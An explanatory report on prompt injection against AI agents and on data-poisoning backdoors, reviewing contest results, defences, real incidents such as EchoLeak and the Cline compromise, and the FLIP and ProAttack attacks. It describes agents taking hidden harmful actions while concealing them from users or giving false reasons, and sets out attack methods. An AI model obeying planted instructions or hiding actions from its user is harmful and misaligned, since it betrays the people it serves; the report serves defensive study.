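*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits the formal distinction between direct and indirect injection to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023). In a scenario from a 2025 contest, an agent works as a medical clerk and is instructed never to reveal one patient's records to another. A patient who talks the agent into revealing someone else's records has carried out a direct injection. For an indirect injection, the patient would put his instructions in a document that the agent reads while helping another person. NIST also calls indirect injection "agent hijacking", a fitting name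 because a legitimate user starts the task and an outsider takes it over.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection by who is harmed. A jailbreak usually produces content that is harmful whoever receives it, while prompt injection works against the user and harms particular people, for instance by leaking their files. The patient at the clinic doesn't clearly fit either category. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's safety documentation for its GPT-5.6 models instead counts any attempt by a user to override higher-priority instructions as direct injection.

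Someone attempting a jailbreak or a direct injection sees every answer and can try again at once. Someone who plants an indirect injection usually sees no result unless the agent contacts them or does something visible, but they can reach people who would never type the instructions themselves.

### From inbox to unwanted action

The owner of an email assistant might ask it each morning for a summary of urgent mail. Dziemian and colleagues built a test around such a request. The attacker's text, placed in what looked like a marketing email, was meant to make the assistant mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack worked, the owner would receive a normal-looking summary and miss the deadline.

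The attack can work only if the model reads the hidden instruction. The email must get past the spam filter, and the assistant must open it and pass the relevant part to the model. Some programs shorten what they pass on. In the tests described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the software running the agents cut each tool's output to 2,000 characters, so an instruction further down would not have reached the model.

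A model that reads the hidden instructions may ignore them, report them to the owner as suspicious, or follow only some of them. To carry them out, the model needs a suitable tool. For example, an assistant that can only display summaries can't forward a document. The model also needs the right details, such as which message to mark as read, and an attacker who is a stranger to the owner may not know what else is in the inbox.

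The chance that one email succeeds is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(read) × P(obeyed, if read) × P(able to act, if obeyed)

If an assistant reads 40% of an attacker's emails, obeys 0.5% of those it reads, and has the power to carry out the theft half the time, one email in a thousand succeeds. These numbers are invented, but they show why a success rate from a contest is not the chance of a real theft. A contest mainly measures how often the assistant obeys, in a setting where it reads nearly every email and nearly always has the necessary power. Defenders can reduce the chance of theft to zero by removing the tool it requires, however persuasive the email is.

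### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Dziemian and colleagues measured that middle factor in a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. They wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, an agent used tools such as email, shopping or banking services; in 15, it worked on code; and in 8, it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Contestants filled in one piece of text that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a product review or a comment in a file. To succeed, the text had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign of that action.

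The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Agents with ordinary tools were the easiest to mislead (4.8%), followed by those operating a computer (3.1%) and those writing code (2.5%). The coding rate may be lower because Dziemian and colleagues built those scenarios from records of real sessions, which could resemble the models' safety training more closely.

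The secrecy requirement lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives the overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 met the other conditions in 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it probably took that action in about 2% of attempts. A thief who wants one confidential file may not care whether the owner notices afterwards, so the relevant rates for him are the higher ones, which count every harmful action.

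More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of difficult science questions, but contestants succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to attack, and with so few models it could be due to chance. They conclude that the developer's training methods matter more.

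After the contest, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful texts against every model. Of the texts that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. None of the texts that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can practise in private on a free model, but what he learns may be of little use against a well-defended one. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so some attacks need only small changes to work on a new target.

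### Why an earlier contest reported 12.7%

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger challenge, held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. The challenge covered 22 models and 44 scenarios, and contestants could attack directly as users or indirectly through material the agent read. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 made an agent break its rules. Every model broke every kind of rule at least once.

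Dividing the successes by the attempts gives 3.4%, close to the Arena's 3.2%. Zou and colleagues report a higher overall success rate, 12.7%, because they divide by user sessions, and a contestant could make several attempts in one session. If the 12.7% is a simple average over all sessions, there were about 490,000 sessions, with between three and four attempts in each on average.

Gray Swan, the security company that ran both contests, reported rates for individual models in the 2025 challenge of between 1.47% and 6.49%. Those rates can't average 12.7%, so the company must have used a different denominator for them. Judging by the 3.4%, it probably counted attempts. The Arena's rate also depends on the denominator. Contestants there could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 responses. As a share of those, the success rate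 is 12.8% instead of 3.2%.

In the 2025 challenge, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as unauthorised purchases, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Models seem to have resisted malicious instructions from users better than those in documents. But the scenarios for the two kinds of attack were not identical, so the difference may not be due only to where the text appeared.

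### What two hundred tries are worth

An attacker whose attempts each have a 0.5% chance of success can keep trying. Over 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The average is one success per 200 attempts, but some sets of 200 would produce two or three and others none.

Real tries aren't independent. If half of all agents fall for 1% of tries and the other half never do, the average rate is still 0.5%, but 200 tries against a randomly chosen agent succeed at least once only 43% of the time, and more tries can't raise that above 50%. Whenever some targets are harder than others, the formula overstates the chance that repeated tries will succeed against one target.

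Measurements on Claude Opus 4.5 show this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark of strong attacks in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have risen to 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The gap was much larger at 100 attempts, presumably because the attacks had succeeded early on the easier cases and the remaining ones were much harder.

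The Arena results also suggest that attempts did not all have the same chance of success. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken. The actual number was 24, though part of the difference could come from contestants avoiding some scenarios.

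The same model can thus have very different rates, all of them correct.

| What counts as a trial for Claude Opus 4.5 | Share that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt by an Arena contestant | 0.5% |
| One of the 2,679 texts that had already beaten some model | 2.5% |
| One strong attack in the benchmark | 4.7% |
| Up to ten strong attacks | 33.6% |
| One Arena scenario, over the whole contest | 35.1% |
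| Up to 100 strong attacks | 63% |

Tries can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful texts on the Claude and GPT models they had come from, at least half worked again. Suppose that one text in a hundred works half the time and the rest never work. A spammer who sends a single untested text to 200 people again averages one success, but he has a 99% chance of getting none and a 1% chance of getting about a hundred. If he finds a working text before sending it, he can expect a hundred. An attacker with many possible victims therefore gains more from feedback on which texts work than from repeated tries.

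### What contestants had that a stranger lacks

Contestants in the Arena saw the whole conversation before their text appeared in it. They knew which tool the agent had to use and with what details, and they saw its response straight away. An outsider who emails a company's assistant would have to guess what tools it has and what its owner will ask. Dziemian and colleagues also had some providers switch off the filters that normally protect their models. They describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not as the frequency of real attacks.

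Even that bound is too low for some attackers. The secrecy requirement excluded thefts that the agent mentioned to its user, and contestants couldn't continue the conversation after the agent's first response. Many attempts were also experiments or mistakes that an experienced attacker wouldn't send. However, the organisers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models, which may have made them easier to attack. Saved attacks worked on Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

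An agent in daily use may also read thousands of documents from outsiders. Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low attack success rate can then lead to real breaches. If attackers planted one injection among every thousand documents, an agent that read 5,000 a day would meet five. At the Arena's 0.5% rate, it would obey one about every 40 days. Attackers have already used injections against working products, so the risk to an agent's owner depends on how many the agent meets and what it could do after obeying one.

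### Newer models

The Arena's organisers have since held further rounds with new scenarios and newer models, and Reflection AI lists rounds up to August 2026. Fixed collections of attacks go out of date quickly because developers train against them. The rates for the 13 original models therefore apply to late 2025.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) reports results for newer models on a benchmark that allowed the attacker up to 15 attempts.

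| Model | At least one success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If 15 tries at that rate were independent, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases, so here too repetition helped attackers less than independence would predict. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, so the average rate per attempt must be at least 0.13%, since 15 tries can raise the chance at most 15-fold. That 2.0% may not be comparable with the 33.6% success rate against Opus 4.5 within ten attempts, because the two benchmarks may have used different attacks. Schneier concludes that prevention is impossible in general, while developers are getting much better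 at blocking specific cases.

Open-weight models vary even more. Reflection AI tested its own model, Beam, and ten others with the same fixed message, written to look as if it came from the user. In one set of 949 trials per model, the success rate ranged from zero for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 to 43.4% for Inkling 1T. Zero successes in 949 trials are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and that limit applies only to the message tested. Nemotron 3 Ultra's low rate is weak evidence of resistance, because the model often failed to complete its ordinary tasks and so may have been unable to carry out the attacker's.

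The same company's results show that a fixed test can understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Beam followed the fixed message in 3.1% of trials. Gray Swan then attacked it with a program that had learned from human contestants and could make up to 200 attempts in each of 85 scenarios. Few attempts worked, but in most scenarios at least one did.

### Making a model harder to mislead

Developers can train a model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them. OpenAI trained one model to attack others, rewarded it for getting them to violate higher-priority instructions, and used the attacks to strengthen GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic, one known technique worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. On the benchmark that Schneier cites, Sol did about as well as its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.5 (20.0% against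 20.8%). Training may stop the attacks a developer knows about but do little against others.

An easier measure is to tell the model, in its standing instructions, to treat whatever its tools return as data and to follow only the user's request. Reflection AI added a short policy of this kind to its agent software and repeated the 949 trials.

| Model | Success without the policy | Success with the policy |
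| --- | --- | --- |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |

Beam completed almost as many of its ordinary tasks with the policy (86.6%) as without it (87.6%). But the attacker's message was the same in both runs, and a real attacker could rewrite it. Reflection AI warns that its results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

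Another layer of defence is a filter, a separate program that looks for injections before the text reaches the model or checks the model's actions afterwards. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filters that use a trained classifier work better on new wording but have to be very accurate. Suppose that one email in 10,000 contains an injection and a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless mail. The filter would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real injection. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but let more injections through.

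### Limiting what a misled model can do

All these measures lower the chance that the model obeys an injected instruction, but others assume that it sometimes will. David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model handles text from somebody, it should have no more privileges than that person. For example, an assistant shouldn't be able to send mail from its owner's account while a stranger's email is in its context, because the stranger wouldn't be allowed to. An ordinary program has to enforce this by refusing the request to send, because an injection can override a rule that exists only in the model's instructions.

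The rule makes an assistant less convenient, because it can't read an invoice and pay it in one go. Developers can recover some of that convenience by dividing the work between two models. The first, which has no tools, reads the invoice and fills in an amount, a date and an account number. A program checks the format and passes only those fields to the second model, which can make payments. A hidden instruction can't fit into an amount, but an attacker can still supply a false account number, so somebody has to check it against a list of known suppliers.

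Limiting the model's tools doesn't protect the summary. In the contract deadline example, preventing the model from marking messages as read would avoid part of the harm, but the model could still leave out the deadline because it selects what to include. The owner's only protection against that omission is to check the inbox now and then.

Asking a person to confirm each risky action puts a decision outside the model as well. It works best for rare actions that are easy to judge, such as sending a file to an unfamiliar address. A person who has to approve fifty actions a day is likely to start approving them without looking. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's current task, which are hard to spot among routine requests. In some scenarios, the agent also had to give its user a false reason for its actions. A confirmation message should therefore come from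 the surrounding program and show the actual recipient, file or command. If the model writes the message, the attacker may be able to influence its wording too.

Finally, the operator can watch for attacks in progress. David C expects most attackers to need several tries to get their text right, and failed requests to use a tool can reveal an attacker before he succeeds. Monitoring is most useful against an attacker who has to experiment on the target itself. One with his own account on the same service can experiment there instead, and his failures will look like any other customer's unless the operator monitors all accounts together.

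## Prompt injections found in use and who wrote them

Scientists, job seekers, marketers and owners of personal websites have planted instructions for other people's AI systems. Most known examples took no more skill than writing a sentence and hiding it from human readers, and usually nobody knows whether a model followed the instruction. Attacks with a proven effect are rarer, and the attackers had to understand the product they were targeting.

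### Hidden requests for good reviews

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers were hiding instructions in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post their work before peer review. Nikkei found 17 such papers, mostly in computer science, according to heise online's *Give only positive reviews*. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to the start of Nikkei's article, which is kept in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5475*. A commentary, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counts 18 papers and treats the practice as a new form of research misconduct.

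Some researchers hid instructions in their papers, in white letters or a tiny font, telling any AI model reading the paper to review it favourably. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, quotes Nikkei's description of these instructions as one to three sentences long. Many of the researchers seem to have copied the wording from each other, as Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* points out, so they didn't have to write their own.

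Some authors defended the text as a measure against "lazy" reviewers who leave the work to a chatbot. It was badly designed for catching them, because a favourable review doesn't reveal that a chatbot wrote it. Telling the chatbot to include some odd word in the review would have. The Decoder (2025) reports that a professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of one paper, while Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI.

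Anyone can confirm that a paper contains the text by selecting it in the file. It is much harder to show that the text changed a decision. For that to happen, a reviewer would have to give the paper to a model, the model would have to follow the instruction, and the reviewer would have to submit the result largely unchanged. Springer Nature allows reviewers some use of AI, while Elsevier forbids it. Cursor's title claims that the trick works, but even a trial in which a model wrote a kinder review wouldn't show that any of Nikkei's 17 papers received one.

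### Job applications

Schneier sees the papers as an extension of the older trick of hiding instructions in résumés. The earliest example he recalls is from 2023, when Mark Riedl got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to accept that he was an expert on time travel.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report finding 40 web pages with a total of 48 instructions promoting job candidates. Their survey was based mainly on pages collected in October 2025. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one of these efforts in detail. Invisible text on a personal website told AI screening tools to rate the candidate as extremely qualified. Neither team reports that the text got anyone an interview.

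The count leaves out résumés that applicants send directly to employers, which a web crawler can't reach. Applicants are well placed to attempt this attack, because the employer's software has to read the application. But they get hardly any feedback on whether it worked. An applicant who is invited to an interview might have been invited without the hidden text, and a rejection doesn't show whether the software ignored the text or a person found it.

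Khodayari and colleagues found that some application forms also contained hidden instructions, which were meant to expose applicants who let an AI agent apply for them.

### Companies that want assistants to remember them

Some companies have put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one follows a link that opens an AI assistant with text already filled in, containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction as a user preference, the instruction can affect answers weeks later.

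Microsoft (2026) searched for these links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in industries including health, finance and law. All were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made code and website plugins, so the companies didn't need to know how an assistant's memory works. The makers of these tools advertised them as a way to get cited by AI assistants.

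Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It doesn't say how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the instruction. Users can check whether their own assistant saved it, since most assistants have a page that lists saved memories. Microsoft's count of companies is probably too low, because it looked only at links sent by email.

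### Counting injections on the web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and found 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection, which the researchers removed by grouping similar matches and inspecting them. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that read 5,000 random pages a day would come across one of these pages about every 25 days, and less often if it kept to popular websites, where injections were rarer.

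The researchers also ran targeted searches on two services that scan the internet for connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. Of these, 78% were part of the website's own content, and only 1.4% came from users' contributions, such as comments on someone else's site. Most of the writers therefore needed access only to a website they already controlled.

| Purpose of the instruction | Injections | Websites |
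| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a person, product or website | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

These numbers add up to more than 15,387 because an instruction can have several purposes. The most common instruction, with 3,504 copies, is to produce random numbers. Many site owners seem to have wanted to annoy or deter the operators of programs that collect their text without permission, and probably see themselves as the ones under attack. Fewer than one injection in a thousand was meant to steal data.

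Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the injections. A template can be common without many people copying it, because a single owner who adds a sentence to every page of a large site can contribute hundreds of injections to the count. Five of the ten most common templates appeared on only one or two websites each, and together those five make up more than a quarter of the total.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions worked by choosing 100 different ones and asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They supplied each page in four formats, from plain text to the server's complete response. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models reading plain text followed it in 8% of runs, and commercial models followed it in five of 800. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

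The result doesn't show what an agent with tools would have done, since the models could only write summaries. Some models failed to follow an instruction only because the page was too long for them to process. Outside the experiment, many of these injections would never reach a model. About half are in HTTP headers, information that a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display, and a program that passes only the page's text to the model leaves them out.

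### Pages with more dangerous instructions

Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for phrases typical of prompt injections, sorted the results with its Gemini model, and checked them by hand. The injections were mostly pranks, self-promotion, and attempts to influence summaries or keep AI agents away. A few aimed to steal data or delete the user's files, but these looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

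The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals for it, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand.

Unit 42 used data from its own security monitoring. Attempts to produce irrelevant output were again the largest group, at 28.6%, but 14.2% of the injections aimed to destroy data, compared with about 1% in the survey by Khodayari and colleagues. Unit 42 gives no totals, and a security company's monitoring probably picks up more malicious websites than a general crawl does. One page in its collection had instructions for agents to send $5,000 to the attacker's account on an online payment service, and another had instructions to make a donation.

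The most elaborate page, which Unit 42 reported in December 2025, advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad-review system approve the scam. The author hid them in different ways, encoded some and repeated others in several languages. This took more work than a prank, but it required only the author's own website and methods that others had already described. The author may not have known which of the 24 attempts, if any, would work. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a page deceived an ad-review system in actual use.

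### EchoLeak

Researchers at the security company Aim Security developed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and made it public in June 2025. Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. A hidden sentence was one part of the attack. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* (2025) how one email from a stranger could make Copilot send out internal data without the recipient clicking on anything.

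The EchoLeak email had to get past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. The attacker also needed a way to receive the data, because Copilot removed links to outside websites and the user's browser would load material only from approved addresses. The researchers found a gap in each defence. To do this, they had to know how Copilot displays its answers and which addresses Microsoft trusted, and to test their ideas on the product itself. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak shows that such a theft was possible in a widely used product, but not that one took place.

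### The compromise of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an AI agent to answer problem reports on GitHub, the website where they develop the program. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. The report's title went directly into the prompt of the agent, which could run commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, tested the weakness on a copy of the project. He wrote a title that presented installing extra software as a necessary first step, and the agent obeyed in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, which had resisted 99.5% of attempts in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Installing software is a normal part of a coding agent's work, and the model had no chance to inspect what the software would do.

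An attacker who got this far still couldn't publish a new version of Cline, because the agent's job had no access to the necessary credentials. But that job shared temporary storage with another automated job, which released a test version every night and had credentials that also worked for the versions ordinary users install. To exploit this, an attacker had to know how GitHub's automation handles the shared storage and how the software marketplaces assign publishing rights. A tool that Khan had released earlier could carry out part of the attack.

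Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on February 9 after getting no useful reply. Cline removed the agent that day and tried to cancel its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong one. On February 17 somebody used the remaining credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads.

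The altered version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking the user. Cline says the altered version delivered no malicious code and that the extensions for code editors, a much more valuable target, were not affected. Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the theft of the credentials to January 27, nearly two weeks before Khan published, and concludes that the evidence fits a security researcher's demonstration better than a criminal campaign.

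Cline confirmed the unauthorised release, but the evidence about how it began is less direct. Khan had noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly releases, with a trace typical of his own tool. He thought the problem-report agent was the most obvious way in, though he couldn't be sure. According to the later investigation, the attack started with injected report titles.

### What these sources miss

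The skilled attacks became public largely because security researchers look for flaws and publish what they find. Researchers have less reason to write about a product they failed to break, and criminals won't report emails that had no effect. A company that discovers a theft may keep it quiet. Nobody can therefore calculate the success rate of real attacks from the published cases.

Surveys of the web are biased towards crude injections because they search for well-known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tell the model to drop its task and do something else, but many of their search phrases were instructions of that kind, so the figure partly reflects the search. They could have missed instructions in unusual wording, in another language or inside an image, as well as those that a website shows only to AI agents. They describe their count as a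 lower bound. Google's scan has similar gaps and leaves out most social media, where people have also seen injections.

Summaries of these reports can introduce errors. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the summary buttons to more than 50 companies, but Microsoft counted 50 prompts from 31 companies. The OECD labels its text as AI-generated. The headline about Cline similarly reports about 4,000 downloads as 4,000 compromised machines, although one developer or automated system can download a program several times.

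Private messages are the largest gap in these counts. Microsoft's search of email traffic covered only links that open an assistant with a prompt about memory or trusted sources. An email written in ordinary business language to mislead one company's assistant would not appear in any of the counts unless the company noticed and reported it.

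## Attacks that fit more than one definition

The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons planted instructions that could affect an assistant's answers for weeks, as poisoned training data might, without interfering with the model's training. Several other attacks also fall between label flipping, backdoors and prompt injection, or fit two of these categories. Some require little access but a lot of skill, so an attack's name can be a poor guide to who could carry it out.

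### A backdoor made only of wrong labels

In the BadNets experiments, the researchers put the trigger on training images and gave those images false labels. Someone who only labels images can't add a trigger to them, but Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that false labels alone can plant a backdoor in a model trained on unaltered images. They call their method FLIP.

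The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, meant to make the model classify trucks as deer. With 1,000 labels changed, or 2% of the total, the attack succeeded on 99.4% of trucks with the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.8 percentage points according to the paper's summary, but by 1.7 points (from 92.4% to 90.7%) according to its table of results.

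None of the victim's training images contained the trigger pattern. The attack works because training only adjusts the model's parameters, and ordinary images with well-chosen false labels can push those parameters in nearly the same direction as images with the trigger.

To find those labels, the attacker first trains a model of his own with a conventional backdoor, using altered images, and saves its parameters at many points during training. The victim never receives this model. The attacker then picks one of the saved points, θₖ, and compares two single training steps from there. One step uses a batch that includes altered images and leads to θₖ₊₁. The other uses the original versions of those images with trial labels, and leads to φₖ₊₁. The mismatch between the two is

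mismatch = ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²

where the double bars mean the distance between two sets of parameters. The attacker adjusts the trial labels to make the mismatch smaller, and repeats this from other saved points. If the mismatch were zero at every step, training on the original images would reproduce the backdoored model exactly.

The trial labels are mixtures, such as 60% deer and 40% truck, but a real label must be a single class. The attacker ranks the images by how much more weight the trial label gives to a wrong class than to the right one, then flips the labels of the highest-ranked images. Jha and colleagues compared this with relabelling randomly chosen trucks as deer.

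| Labels changed | Success with FLIP | Success with random trucks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 87.2% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 23.0% |
| 5,000 | not tested | 94.9% |

The 94.9% is probably the result of ordinary label flipping rather than a backdoor. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of trucks, so by then every truck had a false label, and the model would presumably have mistaken trucks for deer even without the pattern. Overall accuracy fell by about nine points to 83%, which is nearly the most it could fall from misclassifying trucks, since they make up a tenth of the test set.

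FLIP also often fails in some settings. With a trigger of three altered pixels, 1,000 flips gave a success rate of only 21.2%. With the wave pattern and a much larger network of a different design, the same number of flips gave 48.0%.

FLIP is label flipping by NIST's narrow definition, because the attacker changes only training labels. It is also a backdoor, because the model misbehaves only when the pattern is present. The attacker needs the same access as for label flipping, but also a practitioner's skill to train models and optimise the labels. The attack takes little computing, at just under an hour on one graphics card for the simplest version. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's exact network but does need a copy of the training images, and the attack is weaker with only some of them.

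Jha and colleagues have in mind a group of crowd workers acting together. A lone worker who labels a random 2% of CIFAR-10 would label 1,000 images, but on average these would include only 20 of the 1,000 images that FLIP selected. A company that labels the whole dataset, or an insider who can edit the finished label file, could change all 1,000 of those labels.

Labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. When the teacher had a conventional backdoor, students trained on clean images gave the attacker's answer for only 0.2% of triggered inputs. An adapted version of FLIP reliably passed the backdoor on to students. An attacker who publishes a teacher model supplies every label, but still has to persuade a developer to use it.

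### Finding the false labels

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested how a developer without trusted labels could defend against FLIP. They flipped 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels, which made the attack on trucks succeed 99.7% of the time, and then tried several ways of finding the flipped labels.

One check compares each image with the 20 images most similar to it. A picture labelled "cat" is suspicious if most of its neighbours are labelled "dog". Many earlier defences measure similarity using the internal calculations of a model trained on the suspect data, but that model has learned to fit the false labels, so it treats the mislabelled dogs as similar to cats. With this measure, a flipped label looked more suspicious than a correct one in only 54.6% of comparisons, barely better than chance. With DINOv2, a public image model trained without the labels, the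 figure rose to 96.7%.

Dey and Islam then deleted suspicious images and retrained the victim. Their best method compared each image with the average image of each class, as represented by DINOv2. It deleted about 6% of the data and cut the attack's success rate on trucks from 99.7% to 0.2%. On three harder pairs of classes, including dogs and cats, about 24% of triggered images still fooled the model. SPECTRE, a defence that Jha and colleagues recommend, did nearly as well on trucks but deleted 20% of the data. With the same number of deletions on dogs and cats, the attack still succeeded 51.3% of the time.

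An attacker who knows which check the developer uses can avoid the label flips it would detect. When the simulated attacker did this, the check based on class averages found only 1.4% of the flips. But avoiding detection weakened the attack. After the developer deleted 5% of the data, the model classified between 14% and 24% of dog images with the trigger as cats, compared with 94.7% when the attacker could choose labels freely and the developer did nothing. Deletion accounted for only 4 to 5 percentage points of that drop. A more skilled attacker could probably do better, because the simulated one didn't redo FLIP's optimisation to evade the check.

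The method may also be less effective on other data. DINOv2 was trained on web pictures that resemble those in CIFAR-10, and Dey and Islam didn't test the method on images unlike that training data, such as medical scans.

### A backdoor with every label correct

Checking labels can't expose a backdoor whose training examples are all labelled correctly. In *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023) built such a backdoor, ProAttack, for programs that sort text into categories. These programs add a question to each text before the model reads it, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. The attacker words the question differently for some of the positive reviews and keeps the usual wording everywhere else.

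Every review keeps its true label, but the unusual wording appears only in positive reviews, so the model learns to treat it as a sign of a positive review. When someone later uses that wording in a negative review, the model classifies it as positive. In tests on film reviews, offensive tweets and news stories, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time and hardly changed accuracy on text with the usual wording. The model attacked in these tests was BERT, an early language model much smaller than those behind today's chatbots.

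True labels normally make it harder to train a model to respond to a trigger. In the simple spam filter, the weight of the spammer's phrase fell in proportion to the filter's error, which was 0.98 for obvious spam labelled "not spam". If he puts the phrase in an obviously legitimate email with the same label, the error is only 0.02, because the filter already classifies the email correctly. For the same initial effect, he would need about 49 times as many emails, or emails on which the filter makes larger errors.

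*Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024) makes a similar argument about language models and calls ProAttack's performance inconsistent. The paper proposes a rival attack, so its criticism isn't neutral, but the criticism is still a reason to doubt that the near-perfect scores would hold in other settings. According to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, six altered examples were enough in some tests with very little training data. If those tests used 16 or 24 examples per class, as the 2023 tests did, the six made up at least a quarter of the target class.

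A 2025 version of the research also covered summaries of radiology reports. NTU, the Singapore university where some of the researchers work, reports in *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025) that attempts to make the model wrongly say no treatment was needed succeeded 78% to 81% of the time. Between 97% and 100% of the manipulations got past one defence, and between 21% and 85% got past another.

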